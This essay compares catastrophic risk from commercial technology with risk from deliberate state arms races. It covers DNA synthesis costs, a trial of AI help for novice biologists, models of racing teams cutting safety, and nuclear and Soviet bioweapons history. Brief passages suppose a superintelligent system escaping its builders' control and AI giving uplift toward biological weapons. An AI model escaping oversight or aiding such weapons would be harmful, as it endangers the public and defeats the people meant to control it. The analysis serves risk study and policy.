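A safe first strike would become possible if, for example, new technology let each nuclear power track the other's missile submarines. Each side could then hope to destroy the other's forces in one attack, and would fear that the other hoped to do the same. Companies might supply the sensors, but this kind of disaster would still require two hostile states with nuclear weapons.

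Global warming is the best example of an invisible-hand process. Drivers and factory owners burn fuel for their own purposes, and together they heat the planet though none of them wants to. Bostrom imagines a world in which the same emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3, a catastrophe that would require no weapons. He thinks half the world's population might adopt a harmful practice even if it saved each person less than 1 per cent of their income.

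An example of the accidental kind is the remote possibility that a physics experiment could convert the Earth into a strange form of matter. Bostrom counts a disaster as this kind only if the people involved would have gone ahead even without a rival. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Suppose the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and resolving the doubt would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders might have tested the bomb anyway because they feared Germany would get one first. Bostrom would then group the disaster with first strikes, since rivalry would have made the risk seem worth taking.

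### How many people have the power

How much destruction small groups could cause depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm each attack does. Bostrom supposes five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. Terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead release a disease that killed billions, one success would be enough to destroy civilisation, which he expects would probably happen within a few years.

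The number of people who have the ability also matters. Suppose that n people could each cause a catastrophe, and that each independently has a probability p of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is one in a million, the chance is 0.01 per cent a year with 100 such people, 1 per cent with 10,000, and 63 per cent with a million. A company that makes a dangerous tool cheaper or simpler can therefore raise the risk without making it more powerful. The value of p is hard to estimate because people who spend years learning biology may be less inclined to mass murder than the average person, or more likely to have colleagues who would notice.

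### Joy's contrast

Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that the source of the danger was shifting from governments to companies. He described the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century as largely military technologies from government laboratories, which took rare materials, secret information or large-scale facilities to build. By contrast, companies were doing almost all the development of genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, which had clear commercial uses. He feared that these technologies would let individuals and small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone.

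Joy was most worried about things that copy themselves. An engineered microbe can multiply, so an attacker would not need the huge stockpile that mass killing with drones would require. Joy also thought the danger would build up through "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances", which is close to the definition of an invisible-hand process.

Joy overstated the contrast between governments and companies. Governments ran biological weapons programmes, and public money paid for much of the basic research in genetics. Joy himself had worked for DARPA, putting a version of the Unix operating system on the internet. He was also wrong about timing. He thought machines able to build almost anything out of molecules would probably become feasible within 20 years, and nobody has built one.

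The risk that small groups will cause a catastrophe depends more on a tool's price, the skill needed to use it and whether the seller checks buyers than on who funded the original invention. A terrorist who can order a tool online benefits equally whether it came from a company's laboratory or a defence programme.

### Harmful inventors must work in secret

The economist Matt Clancy gives reasons why technology has mostly done more good than harm. Inventing takes work, so people usually invent things that they or their customers want. Difficult research also increasingly requires large teams of specialists. Vaccine developers can advertise for colleagues, publish results and ask for advice, but a terrorist group developing a weapon has to recruit in secret and may be reported. Open research also gives the police better tools, from satellite surveillance to tests that detect new diseases in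 sewage.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. In 1995 it released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. The case shows that the apocalyptic residual exists, and also how hard it was for a secretive group to carry out a catastrophic attack.

Clancy worries that AI will weaken this protection. A disturbed person with a moderate amount of money might get from a language model the expertise that once required a team, without having to recruit colleagues or trust them to keep a secret. His argument also applies less to people who misuse an invention than to people who have to make one. Legitimate researchers can do the difficult work openly, and a small group then needs secrecy only for the last step. The protection again depends on how much work conversion takes.

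### The price of DNA

Biotechnology is the best available test of these arguments, because diseases can spread by themselves and companies sell many of the tools. Researchers order synthetic DNA to develop medicines and vaccines, but people could also use it to make dangerous viruses. In 2002 scientists assembled the first infectious virus from synthetic DNA, for more than $10 per nucleotide, or letter of the genetic code. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands.

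Other sources show a smaller fall. Carlson (2022), who has collected prices since 2000, puts the cost of a synthetic gene at $4 per letter in 2003 and 2 cents in 2017, so a gene of 1,000 letters fell from $4,000 to $20. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* gives about $25 per letter pair in 1999 and less than 15 cents today, while CFG's *Emerging biotech atlas part two* gives 10 to 30 euro cents per letter. Prices depend on the supplier and the complexity of the sequence. Short fragments are far cheaper than finished genes. An update of Carlson's figures, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), reports claims of a tenth of a cent per letter or less for some fragments.

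These prices may not keep falling. Many companies have sold DNA for less than it cost them to make, and some went bankrupt. Demand for DNA is also more limited than demand for transistors, because every new phone needs its own transistors, while a drug company needs only one copy of a finished DNA sequence, which living cells can then copy. Carlson therefore sees "no technological determinism here" and thinks that prices could sometimes rise.

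Cheaper DNA gives the capability claim only limited support, because a buyer still needs laboratory skill to turn the DNA into a working virus, and suppliers can refuse suspicious orders. If skill is now the main obstacle, a further fall in price will make little difference, but a machine that teaches the skill could make a large one.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could teach laboratory skills. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the filters that normally block dangerous requests were switched off.

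Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They worked on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

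The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

AI seems to have helped with some of the work. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In one of those four, keeping human cells alive, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group reached the step in 21 of them. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

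The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and chemicals to use, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. The groups with and without AI both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

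### Why the trial does not settle the question

The result is strong evidence that mid-2025 models could not quickly turn most novices into capable virologists. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and a group of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rates, both with and without AI, were far lower.

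However, so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect if AI doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, and a 73 per cent chance if AI tripled them.

The models have also changed since August 2025. Their sudden improvement at writing exploits suggests that a model's failure at a task does not reliably predict how its successor will do. Their help with laboratory work may improve more slowly than their hacking, because good written instructions do not give a novice manual skill. But newer systems that specialise in biology make fewer mistakes when analysing genetic sequences and writing laboratory instructions, and wrong sequences were one of the main problems in the trial.

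The participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI and no software connecting models to automated laboratory equipment. They were also novices. AI might help an expert who lacks one skill much more than it helps a beginner, because a trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

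In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist, so completing its tasks is very different from making a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. They practised the steps separately and never had to combine them. They also did not have to hide their work, and Clancy considers the need for secrecy one of the main obstacles.

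Developers have taken precautions without waiting for proof that their models are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Anthropic had not found that the model could do this, but the trial does not show that the safeguards were unnecessary. If AI raised the number of people able to cause a catastrophe from 10,000 to 14,000, the annual risk in the earlier example would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. An effect of that size would be hard to detect in a trial but would matter a great deal over several decades.

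### Can defences keep up?

The tools that make biological attacks easier also improve defence. Synthetic DNA was important in developing the Covid-19 vaccines, and faster vaccines and better disease monitoring could stop an outbreak that would once have killed millions. Covid-19 directly and indirectly killed more than 20 million people. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 60 times that number, so even a much worse pandemic might not reach it. However, someone who designed a disease to kill could try to make it deadlier than natural diseases usually are.

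Defences can change whether an invention is a black ball. Nielsen once thought the laws of physics and a civilisation's level of technology determined whether a simple recipe for destroying it could exist. He now thinks it also depends on accidents of history, such as which diseases people's immune systems can already fight. A virus that would devastate one population might be harmless to another that has already met a similar one.

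Economic growth may increase spending on safety. Clancy describes a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones in which, as people become richer, they get less satisfaction from additional goods and care more about staying alive, so they put more of their research into safety. In the United States, drugs and medical devices have grown from about 2 per cent of patents to more than 10 per cent. This fits the model, but most of these products treat ordinary illnesses and would do little against an engineered virus.

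Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the model in 2020 by assuming that growth also creates new dangers. Safety research may then fall behind even if it grows quickly. A society can pass through a "time of perils", when it has technology powerful enough to destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could lower the total risk by ending this period sooner.

Suppose the dangerous period has a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. If it lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 63 per cent, and if faster growth shortens it to 50 years, the risk falls to 39 per cent. But if faster growth also brings dangerous inventions sooner and doubles the annual risk to 2 per cent, the total over 50 years is about 64 per cent, which is no better than 100 years at the lower risk. Speeding up commercial progress therefore reduces the danger only if protective technologies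 speed up more than harmful ones.

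## How does the danger compare with that of deliberate state arms races?

Nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with commercial biotechnology, but governments have already built weapons that could kill a large share of humanity. Nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons are the best evidence of what states do when they race on purpose.

### The nuclear record

The American nuclear programme began as a race against Germany. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and this fear drove the Manhattan Project for most of the war. German scientists never came close to building one. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known this, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recall in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. The United States tested its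 first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, it and the United States built most of the world's nuclear weapons. The global total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). By January 2026 the total had fallen to 12,187 warheads, and Russia and the United States still held almost 86 per cent of them.

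That total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on high alert. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

The remaining weapons could still cause a catastrophe. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Most would starve, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other scientists think less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but even a quarter of the estimated deaths would exceed Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion.

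Nuclear war could also start by mistake. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had entered the live system. Officers checked satellites and radars and found no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

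No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record is consistent with both a worrying risk of nuclear war and a much smaller one. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 45 per cent chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 92 per cent.

### The Soviet biological programme

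In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then greatly expanded its own programme in secret. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Work on smallpox as a weapon continued after the World Health Organization declared in 1980 that the disease no longer existed in nature.

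The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and was no longer competing with the Soviet Union. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said that the possibility that the Americans would catch up had encouraged them to put performance ahead of safety. As with the German bomb, fear of a rival's programme mattered more than what the rival was actually doing.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, but in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had been responsible. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the outbreak stayed small. If smallpox had escaped instead, it could have started an epidemic among people whose countries were giving up vaccination.

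Ordinary research can cause similar accidents. The genetic sequence of the influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 and 1978 suggests that the virus came from a laboratory. But a weapons programme adds to the danger by producing large quantities of microbes that scientists have chosen or altered to kill. Its secrecy also makes it harder for doctors and foreign governments to respond when one escapes.

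### Do arms races lead to war?

The evidence on whether arms races lead to war is mixed. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace found that 23 of 28 serious disputes between countries in an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 between countries that were not. Critics objected that he counted the two world wars many times, once for each pair of countries that fought.

Later research found a more limited connection between arms races and war. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Michael Horn, which found that brief periods of rapid arming did not make war more likely. In 1997 Susan Sample found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but not those that involved nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals. Countries may also arm because they already expect a war, in which case the arms race is partly a result of the danger.

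The exception for nuclear build-ups matters for the comparison with commerce because nuclear weapons may make leaders more cautious. A deliberate nuclear race could therefore reduce the number of wars while making the worst possible war much deadlier. The net effect is hard to estimate from an average over past conflicts because no recorded war involved two large nuclear arsenals.

### Why racers give up safety

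A race can also end in disaster without a war if the competitors skimp on safety. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a contest between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

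A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable any of them is, including itself. They then all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut in safety raises the risk of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

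s = µ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

For example, with µ at 1.5, two teams with the maximum enmity choose a safety level of 0.75 and face a 25 per cent chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance rises to 70 per cent. With two teams and an enmity of 0.75, the chance is zero. A higher µ also lowers the risk, because it makes skill more important than cutting corners.

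The formula applies to companies as well as states. Companies probably have less enmity towards each other, since a firm that loses a market can still survive, but there may be more of them. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 25 per cent chance of disaster as two states with an enmity of 1, because enmity multiplied by the number of competitors is 2 in both cases.

More information can make the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 25 to 50 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and to about 52 per cent if each also knows its rival's. A team that learns it is weak has a stronger reason to skimp on safety, and a leader that sees a close rival may do the same.

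This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a team slightly behind still has a good chance of winning. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are more decisive. Except when small leads are very decisive, races are also safer if rivals know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own, because some discover that they are far apart and compete less. If Alexander is right that a country two years behind in AI has only slightly worse AI, small leads are not very decisive and there is less reason to sacrifice safety.

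### When the laggard is dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time, so each can use it now or wait until it is safer. Whether the trailing state cuts corners depends on how capable it is and how hostile the two states are to each other.

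A simplified version of the choice shows why. Suppose that the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. Losing costs it e, and a disaster costs it 1. If it uses the technology now, it has a probability w of winning and d of causing a disaster, and otherwise loses. Using it now is the better choice when

e > d/(w + d).

If w is 40 per cent and d is 10 per cent, a laggard takes the risk when e is above 0.2. If it is so far behind that w is 2 per cent, it takes the risk only when e is above 0.83. A capable and hostile laggard is therefore dangerous, while one that is far behind or only moderately hostile is more likely to wait.

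Helping a laggard catch up can raise or lower the risk. A hostile state that is close behind may become more careful once it draws level, because it no longer has to gamble. But a moderately hostile state that would not have used the technology while behind may start using it after catching up. Commercial technology often helps laggards catch up, so it can have either effect.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make disaster more likely. Suppose a state uses a weak version of a weapon, with a 5 per cent risk of disaster, because the strongest version has a 30 per cent risk. If engineers reduce the strongest version's risk to 15 per cent, the state may switch to it, tripling the risk of disaster. The improvement would help only if the state was already using the strongest version, or if engineers made that version much safer than this.

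There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a game in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

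Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Both results contradicted the registered predictions. In a later analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind were also more likely to choose unsafe development, but the effect was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. The setbacks harmed only the player who took the risk, so the game provides little evidence about how people treat a danger that everyone shares.

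### Companies can race without governments

Competition between companies might be enough to cause a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for commercial leadership in AI, with no race between states. A catastrophe would destroy what all of them have at stake, but each company counts only its own loss. With three equal companies, each takes into account about a third of the danger that its speed adds.

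The model covers a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint gains, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 per cent.

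These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chooses how strongly speed affects a company's chance of winning so that the companies in the model race at the assumed pace. The model shows that a race can be very dangerous even if no company is indifferent to catastrophe and no government takes part, but it does not show that real companies face such a risk.

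Companies may slow down if the danger is large enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that share the risk of a disaster. They race when the risk is low and slow down when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. But *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that poor monitoring makes it harder for firms to stop. Those that would stop if their rivals did may keep going, each waiting for the others to give up first.

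### Great-power competition as a root cause

Rivalry between powerful states could raise several kinds of risk at once. The *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* from Founders Pledge, which advises donors, calls it a "root driver" of catastrophic risk. According to the report, such competition has sped up the development of transformative technologies, and sometimes caused it. The report groups the seven effects it examines under a greater risk of war, a greater risk of accidents and the spread of dangerous technologies.

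The history of nuclear and biological weapons fits this argument. Rivalry produced the warheads, the hurried decisions and the secret laboratories, so less rivalry could have reduced all three. A treaty on one weapon, by contrast, leaves states free to compete over another.

But Founders Pledge acknowledges that it is very uncertain how large these effects are and, in some cases, whether they raise or lower the risk. For instance, competition may also lead governments to pay for vaccines or better warning systems. The argument doesn't show that rivalry is a larger source of risk than commerce, because a root cause can contribute to many dangers and still be responsible for only a small part of each.

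### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build artificial superintelligence is dangerous even for the state that expects to win. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost all intellectual tasks. Supporters of an American project to build it usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they count against racing.

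If superintelligence could destroy a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, the rival would see a project to build it as a threat to its own survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, hoping to keep the war limited. The racing state could avoid this danger if its rival did not understand the technology, but that contradicts the starting assumptions. It could also avoid the danger if the rival did not know about the project, which is unlikely for such a large one, or if the rival expected to win the race itself, in which case the racing state's victory is far from certain.

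The racing state might also lose control of the system. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces could presumably also threaten the country that built it. Even if the government stayed in control, the few people who commanded the system could become too powerful for elections and courts to restrain. A hurried, secret project would make both outcomes more likely.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. The illustrative figures below show how much a state gains from each outcome in a trust dilemma.

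| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

With these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and the state should race even if it were sure that its rival would hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

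These arguments are strongest against governments that believe victory would be decisive. A government that expects gradual military gains from AI has less reason to fear sudden defeat, but also less reason to race for superintelligence. Leaders may also be confident they can control the system, or consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Companies that improve AI for paying customers might come close to superintelligence without a separate military project. A rival government might then believe it was in a race that the first government had never decided to join. This possibility complicates Katzke and Futerman's view that states could tell whether a rival was racing because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI.

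### Comparing the two routes

The table compares deliberate state racing with dangers that commercial innovation could create without a state weapons programme.

| | Deliberate state racing | Commercial innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum destruction | Existing nuclear arsenals might kill billions | Engineered diseases or uncontrolled AI might, but nobody has shown this |
| Number of actors | Nine nuclear-armed states | Potentially thousands of companies, groups and individuals |
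| Optimisation for harm | High, since engineers design weapons to destroy | Usually low, since companies design products to sell |
| Secrecy | Often extreme | Lower for products on sale, higher for research |
| Warning time | Years to build an arsenal, minutes to respond to an attack | Often years of visible progress, but misuse may come without warning |
| Defensive benefit | Deterrence, with little protection if it fails | Often large, such as vaccines and software repairs |

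Deliberate arms races seem more dangerous in that they could cause more destruction at worst and their products are optimised for harm. Governments have spent decades making nuclear weapons reliable and preparing to deliver them quickly, while most commercial products would first have to be converted into weapons. This difference is smallest for AI systems that write software, because an attacker may be able to use the same skills without altering the system.

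Commercial innovation looks more dangerous than a state arms race in the number of actors it could involve. Nine states that each had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year would together pose about the same risk as 9,000 people who each had a one-in-a-million chance. Governments can also deter other governments by threatening to retaliate, but this does not work against someone who is willing to die. So far, however, the ability to cause a catastrophe has not spread to thousands of people, and Aum Shinrikyo failed to cause one despite having far more resources than most groups.

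Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for about two decades, and a company selling products to the public could hardly do the same. But AI companies can keep their most capable models to themselves, and national rivalry may give them more reason to do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would promote secrecy and hinder public debate about the dangers. Officials might then accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they consider falling behind unacceptable.

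Very fast commercial progress could also reduce warning time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point by imagining a century of events squeezed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which lasted 13 days, would have taken about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American discussions, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Technology may speed up this much while people and institutions do not, so governments would have less time to understand each new danger.

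The defensive benefits of commerce are a strong argument in its favour, but nuclear deterrence may have benefits too. If the nuclear race prevented another world war, it saved many lives while exposing everyone to a small chance of a much worse war. Nobody can observe how the last 80 years would have gone without nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say whether the benefit outweighed the risk.

The evidence for catastrophic risk is much stronger for deliberate arms races than for commercial innovation. The weapons exist, governments keep many of them ready, and false alarms have already happened. For most commercial technologies, including hobby drones, the claim that the danger is comparable is probably false. It is more plausible for biotechnology and advanced AI, where a single accident or attack might spread without a large arsenal. Even for these technologies, the claim depends mainly on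 abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

### Does faster growth raise or lower the risk?

Faster growth could shorten the "time of perils", when a society has dangerous technology but cannot yet afford much protection. This would reduce only some of the dangers. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a technology in use, from step hazard, the danger of making a more powerful version. ("State" here means a condition, not a country.) State hazard builds up over time, so getting through a dangerous stage sooner reduces it. Step hazard comes with each advance, however long the society waits between advances.

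If a society has to make ten risky advances, each with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 18 per cent whether the advances take ten years or fifty. But if hurrying leaves less time for safety work and doubles the risk of each advance, the total rises to about 34 per cent. Faster growth is therefore safer if most of the danger comes from living with existing technology, but more dangerous if most of it comes from hurried advances.

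Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue that faster growth across the whole economy will often lower total risk, because people sooner become rich enough to pay for safety. They allow for exceptions when policy fails badly or when acceleration itself adds enough danger.

These exceptions matter for both state and commercial races. Even in a rich society, a company that bears a third of the danger has too little reason to slow down. State arms races have a further disadvantage because they speed up weapons more than the rest of the economy. A missile programme can bring the dangerous technology sooner without making people much richer, whereas commercial growth raises incomes, which is the benefit Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument depends on.

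In a 2024 paper, Charles Jones asked how much danger a society should accept in return for growth. In a simple version of his model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. The society can stop using AI at any time. It should continue while a year of life is worth less than 10 years of consumption, because 10 per cent growth divided by 1 per cent risk is 10.

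Suppose that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at the start. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of happiness, the value of a year of life rises slowly, reaching ten years of consumption after 40 years. People would then be about 55 times as rich, but the total chance of extinction would be about 33 per cent. If each doubling instead adds half as much happiness as the one before, the society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent.

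Jones calculates what a society as a whole should choose for itself. A company or government in a race may continue for much longer, because it receives much of the reward for winning and imposes much of the danger on others. The calculation also leaves out future generations. If their lives count, extinction is a greater loss and the society should stop sooner.

### How the two routes combine

Commerce can make it cheaper for states or small groups to get weapons that they already want. The Soviet Union needed tens of thousands of people and a network of special institutes for its biological weapons. Today a government could buy equipment, synthetic DNA and AI systems developed for medicine. It would still need skilled staff and have to decide to break the Biological Weapons Convention, but its programme could probably be smaller and easier to hide.

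Commercial technology may also make existing arsenals less stable, for instance if better sensors help one country track another's missile submarines. Kristensen and Korda say that AI already contributes to the systems that command nuclear forces, and think it is used mainly for support work such as training and maintenance. If governments used AI to judge whether an attack was under way, a commercial system's mistake could cause another false alarm.

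State programmes can also increase the danger from small groups. The American National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. Somebody stole it and published it in 2017. A month later the WannaCry attack used it to spread to computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The United States later blamed North Korea, but anyone could have used the published code. Stolen software is often ready to use as a weapon, whereas someone who steals the plans for a missile still has to build the missile.

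Commercial innovation and state racing make each other more dangerous, so their shares of the total risk overlap even when either could cause a catastrophe alone. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 1 per cent with commercial innovation alone, 2 per cent with state racing alone, 6 per cent with both and zero with neither. Ending state racing would cut the risk from 6 to 1 per cent, a reduction of 83 per cent. Ending the commercial source would cut it from 6 to 2 per cent, a reduction of 67 per cent. The two shares add up to 150 per cent because each includes the danger that arises only when both sources are present.

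Gan faces the same problem in separating the commercial prize from each company's neglect of the danger to others as reasons why AI companies race. In the scenario with a 75 per cent risk, removing the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between racing and following a common rule, but the prize accounts for only 65 per cent of the gap when averaged over both orders of removal.

In the example of commerce and states, averaging would assign 3.5 percentage points of the risk to state racing and 2.5 to commerce, which add up to 6. But the risk would fall by 5 points if a government acted only on state racing, and by 4 if it acted only on commerce. To decide which source to tackle first, a government would need to compare those reductions and how hard each would be to achieve.

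## Can a competition that nobody intended be restrained?

Governments have sometimes slowed or reversed deliberate arms races by treaty. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed in Washington to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, and each side then cut its deployed long-range warheads to about 6,000. Both treaties limited weapons that people could count, and their few parties were all governments that had chosen to build those weapons and could choose to stop.

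A competition that grows out of commerce is harder to limit this way. Phone makers helped make drone parts cheap, and no government could have offered to stop them in return for a concession from a rival, because no government was directing them. A treaty that banned a finished weapon would also leave each side's latent military capability in place. For hacking skill, it is unclear what a treaty could require each side to count.

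On the other hand, governments that never wanted to race have less to give up by stopping. If each would hold back once it was confident that the other would too, reliable information might be enough. Deliberate races can also be very hard to stop. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The plan failed even though only the United States had nuclear weapons at the time, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons from this period for other technologies.

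### Telling weapons from products

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why some arms treaties succeed and others fail. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the outcome depends on what governments can find out about each other and what they risk in the process. They describe technologies by two features. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It is low when military and civilian versions look alike, come from the same factories, operate in the same places or need little conversion. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

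When military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), a treaty needs closer monitoring, often by inspectors. When the technology is widely used in both the military and the civilian economy (high integration), inspections are dangerous because inspectors may learn about much more than the treaty covers. For example, an inspector looking for armed drones in a factory may also learn how the country makes power systems for its commercial drones, or which buildings to bomb in a war. Governments can usually cope with one of these problems, but seldom with both.

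| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material |
| Many uses | Possible with few or limited inspections, as with warships | Worst prospects, as with cyber weapons and recent drones |

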